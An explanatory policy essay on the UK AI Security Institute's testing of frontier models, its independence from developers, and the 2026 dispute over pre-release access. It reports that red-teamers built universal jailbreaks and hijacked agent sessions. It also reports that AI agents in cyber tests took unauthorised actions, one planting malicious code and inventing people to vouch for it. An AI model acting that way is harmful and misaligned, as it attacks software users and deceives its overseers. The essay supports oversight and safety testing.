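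A good BioTIER score shows that a system can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones, which is easier than resisting a determined attack. OpenAI's jailbreak test is closer to what the institute does. On hostile prompts about high-risk biology, with no protection beyond the model's training, GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%. The comparison favours Astra because OpenAI generated the prompts by attacking its earlier models, though half came from an attacking system that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. Astra is probably much harder to jailbreak than Sol, but a fixed set of prompts cannot show how well it would resist testers who adapt to its defences, as the institute's do.

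### Repairs and release decisions

At OpenAI, engineers repair flaws in the safeguards, and an internal Safety Advisory Group then considers whether the safeguards as a whole reduce the risk enough for the model to be released. The group works from a confidential report, which the system card summarises publicly.

In its passages about the institute in the ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 cards, OpenAI describes fixes but doesn't report that a finding delayed a release or changed its terms. Anthropic doesn't report this in its September account either. The institute clearly affected what the companies released, since ChatGPT agent came out with seven fewer known vulnerabilities. It may also have caused undisclosed delays, which would be hard to detect because companies seldom publish the release dates they originally planned.

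GPT-5 is the clearest case of a serious finding that did not stop a release. OpenAI released the model before it had finished patching a known jailbreak that beat every layer of safeguards. In the card, OpenAI accepted that people might discover unknown universal jailbreaks after release, but considered the risk small enough because such jailbreaks are hard to find, users who look for them risk a ban, and it could respond quickly to any that became public. By that reasoning, one more jailbreak needs fixing but does not justify a delay. The reasoning is plausible, but it depends heavily on the enforcement system that OpenAI had switched off for the institute.

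By the launch of GPT-5.6, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and fix each jailbreak the institute had reported. The institute still expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing that forecast, which is more useful to readers than a list of completed repairs. The forecast also shows that OpenAI did not need to satisfy the institute before launching the model.

A safeguard test could have more influence on a release decision if the company stated in advance which result would stop the release. Neither company's September account mentions a result that would have counted as a failure. AISI did some of the preparatory work in May 2025, when it published an example of a safety case for safeguards against misuse. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting.

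## Independence: who decides whether the institute tests a model

A tester's independence depends on who pays it, who chooses the models and the dates, who designs the tests, who may publish the results, and whether the tester can stop a release. A tester can be independent in some of these respects but not others. AI companies don't fund the institute, and it has considerable control over how it tests. But it sees a model early only if the developer agrees, and it cannot stop a release. In September 2026, the developer's agreement turned out not to be enough, because the US government could ask the company to hold the model back.

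### Funding and staff

The British government funds the institute, so a harsh finding doesn't reduce the institute's income. Some other testers could lose future contracts over such a finding. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, describes attacks on the model's safeguards by "contracted external testers".

Public funding does not give the institute access to models, though. OpenAI did custom engineering work so that the institute could test its biological safeguards in depth, and it could presumably have declined. Access also helps with hiring, since the institute's website advertises "priority access to top models" to recruits. If the companies withdrew access, the institute would keep its budget but lose much of its appeal to researchers.

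Many of those researchers have worked, or could work, for the companies they now test. The Star reports that most staff can earn up to £145,000 a year and that many turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies to do a government "tour of duty". Some may want an industry job afterwards. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, had a more direct conflict because he was an early investor in Anthropic, but he sold his stake after joining. The sale was an expensive decision, since Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was approaching a possible $900 billion by May 2026.

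### Access, tests and publication

Developers choose which models the institute receives early. The institute describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations". Neither its account nor OpenAI's gives the terms, such as how much notice a company must give before a release, whether the company can review or block publication, and how either side can end the arrangement. The institute calls its newer agreement with Google DeepMind a "research MOU" (memorandum of understanding), a term that does not imply a promise to submit every model.

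A company can also grant access but leave too little time for the most important test. This happened with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). After the institute found a problem with the model's cyber safeguards, OpenAI said it had addressed the problem and that its own testing confirmed the final version blocked all verified serious jailbreaks. The institute could not properly test that version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account.

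"Pre-deployment" is a loose term that can refer to an early prototype, the finished product or something in between. In 2025, Google faced a dispute over whether it had given the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro before release or only afterwards. A statement that the institute tested the model would be true in either case, so only a date can show which happened. Even a date may not be enough if a company first offers a model as a preview, because testing could then come after the public starts using it but before the official launch.

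The institute has more say over the tests themselves. In its biological work with OpenAI, its staff used their knowledge of the system's design to create universal jailbreaks, both by hand and with automated attacks. But OpenAI's policy was still the standard for judging which attacks succeeded.

Control over publication is harder to judge, because when the institute withholds results, outsiders cannot tell whether it chose to do so freely or a company objected. The institute can publish quickly. Its findings on the preview version of Anthropic's Mythos came out six days after Anthropic announced the model. But The Star also reports that the institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. Its biology results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are among the unpublished work.

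The institute has no regulatory power to stop a release. OpenAI describes the biological safeguard testing as continuous work not tied to any one launch, so the testers can keep looking for flaws after a product comes out, but no launch has to wait for them. Anthropic says that outside testers' findings contribute to its "launch decision-making", which leaves the decision with Anthropic.

### Mythos 5.1

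In the spring of 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to the Mythos preview for safety testing. In June, Washington imposed temporary export restrictions on two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and foreign users lost access. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that OpenAI had reportedly limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. American officials were already influencing who could use the most capable models.

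On 1 September Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Fable 5.1, for general use, blocks certain high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in those areas and is available only to vetted users. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the Financial Times' report that Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to the institute before launch, although comparable American organisations had received it. The newspaper called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before release.

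Anthropic gave no public reason for withholding Mythos 5.1 from the institute. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) notes that the company had not linked its decision to the institute's findings. The timing still looked bad, because in August the institute had reported on cyber tests in which AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and invented people to vouch for it.

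The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the previous week, before its public release. In private, officials worried about a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports British fears that only the US government would end up reviewing the most advanced models. The Trump administration had declined to publish its own AI security framework, so such reviews might be even harder for outsiders to check.

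### The White House request and its reversal

A better explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) summarises the report in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a senior official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official also said that the developers were American and that the administration had applied the same policy to "every new frontier model".

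Anthropic appeared to have complied already. It said in its launch announcement that Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations and that the company was working with the US government to widen access. This is better evidence than the timing of the institute's findings, though it does not rule out a second motive.

The official's claim about "every" new model is harder to accept. The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, and Ticong points out that it had also been allowed to test Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had restricted that model to selected American organisations. The official's account can be right only if American reviewers had finished with both models first. That is possible, particularly for Mythos 5, because its restrictions followed a US government review.

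Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. The institute could presumably use those models after launch, as any customer could. It stood to lose access before launch, when its findings could still change the safeguards, and perhaps access to versions with protections removed.

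The stated reason was cybersecurity, and Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, also puts the request in the context of cyber risks. But the request covered whole models, so it would have delayed any early test that needed one. None of these reports mentions a cancelled or delayed chemical or biological test, and it is not known whether the institute had planned any for these models.

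A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that it did not have access to Anthropic's model. The government seems to have argued mostly in private. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its request. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister.

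Reports differ on what the reversal achieved. Butcher writes that the administration "reinstated" the institute's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although Politico had named only the first two companies. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), also from Reuters, makes the weaker claim that developers could now share models early without getting into trouble with the administration. The weaker claim is probably more accurate, because testing remained voluntary and each company still had to decide whether to take part.

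The interruption is usually said to have lasted 17 days, the same as the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 since 1 September, so for that model the interruption lasted at least 40 days.

The institute did get some access afterwards. On 1 December it published cyber results for GPT-6.2 Astra with the model's cyber safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer could not have arranged. Those results do not show whether the institute had the model before its release on 17 November. The reports of the reversal do not name any model that Anthropic then handed over.

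### Does cooperation compromise the tester?

In response to the Mythos 5.1 report, Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute dependent on developers volunteering "has no teeth". Critics of voluntary testing also object that a developer can choose its tester and then benefit from the tester's reputation. In its account of the 2025 collaboration, OpenAI openly lists accountability and trust in its systems among the benefits and says that such work increases the adoption of AI.

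Events in September partly support the complaint that developers choose their own examiners. The same week the Financial Times reported the institute's exclusion, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to a different institute, which had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI. Anthropic was open to some outside scrutiny, but it chose the reviewer.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said that the institute has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, American testing is not a full substitute for British testing, even when it is done well. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expected more such decisions and called any British AI strategy that relies on the institute beyond the next two years "unserious". The October reversal counts against the most pessimistic version of that forecast, but it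 also came from the White House, so it left Britain no less dependent on Washington.

Defenders of the voluntary system can argue that cooperation gives testers better access and can get flaws fixed quickly. In 2025, OpenAI provided weekly meetings and custom test versions, which would be difficult to obtain from an unwilling company. When CAISI found an attack that took over a user's ChatGPT agent session about half the time, OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, told the New York Times, "They actually strengthen their system with us."

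AISI says its safeguards work is meant both to inform governments about AI's risks and to help developers improve their security. A team that spends months helping to repair a system and later tests it is partly judging its own work. Its judgement may still be sound, but this is a reason to want a second tester who had no part in the repairs.

The best evidence that the institute has stayed independent of developers is what it has reported. Besides the findings on Mythos 5, it found that GPT-6 Astra carried out "a range of malicious actions" in simulated environments, including attacks on suppliers of open-source software, as quoted in the critical essay *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*. A tester that wanted only to please developers would probably not have reported either result. But both results concern how AI agents behave, and the institute has published much less about what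 named models can do in biology.

There is also no sign that the institute has softened a finding to protect its access. It has an incentive to do so, because a company that dislikes a report can decline to share its next model without explaining why. The institute's relationship with Anthropic seemed good before Mythos 5.1, since Anthropic had credited it with outside cyber testing in the system card for Claude Opus 5.

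### The AI Biosecurity Lab

On 24 October, less than two weeks after the reported reversal, the government announced an organisation that will depend partly on the same companies. Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes a new non-profit that will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The government is providing £100 million. Two companies have committed up to £200 million more:

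- OpenAI will give £100 million in computing power and model credits, plus access to its most capable relevant models.
- Anthropic will give up to £100 million in model credits, plus model access and technical support.

Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and "will look to provide" access to its models. The institute has worked with all three companies, so the lab involves developers that the institute tests.

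None of the companies' contributions go to the institute that tests their models. They go to the lab, a separate organisation whose announced work is defence against disease outbreaks and biological attacks, not testing models for misuse. The contributions are mostly credits for the companies' own products, which probably cost the companies less than the stated value.

The potential conflict of interest lies with the government, which is setting up the lab and also runs the institute. If a test went badly for OpenAI or Anthropic, ministers might be slower to criticise the company or propose a law it disliked, because it supplies a large share of another British biosecurity project. Ministers could reduce this risk by publishing the terms of the companies' commitments, especially whether a company can withdraw them. The government says the lab will be independent and have a scientific advisory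 committee, but it has not yet given details of the committee.

### Legal powers and outside audits

Newton-Rex argues that governments should make independent safety testing mandatory. Governments already review new drugs and cars for safety. Rishi Sunak set up the institute on a voluntary basis, but he has also said that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

Ministers have so far chosen narrower measures. Butcher reports that Narayan planned to announce changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October, so that companies running critical national infrastructure would face tighter rules on reporting AI-related security breaches. The government would then learn of some failures after they happened, but developers would not be required to give the institute a model.

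A British law that required tests of models sold in Britain would also not have covered Mythos 5.1, the model over which the autumn's dispute began, because Anthropic offered it only to American organisations. If the American government told a company to keep a model in the United States while the British government required a test, the company would have to disobey one of them, and an American company would probably disobey the British. International rules might avoid that conflict. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, has promised to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue common safety standards, but President Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves.

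Legally required tests might also be shallower. A company could obey the law by handing over the finished model a few days before launch, without the unprotected versions or the monitor's reasoning that made the 2025 work so productive. A useful law would have to require access to both, set a minimum testing period, and give the institute the right to publish at least its main conclusion.

Independent auditing is the other route, and American policy has moved towards it. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. Auditors could make testing more regular, and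 a common standard such as AEF-1, which SecureBio already aims to follow, would make their reports easier to compare. But each company would choose and pay its own auditor, whereas the institute at least does not depend on the companies for income.
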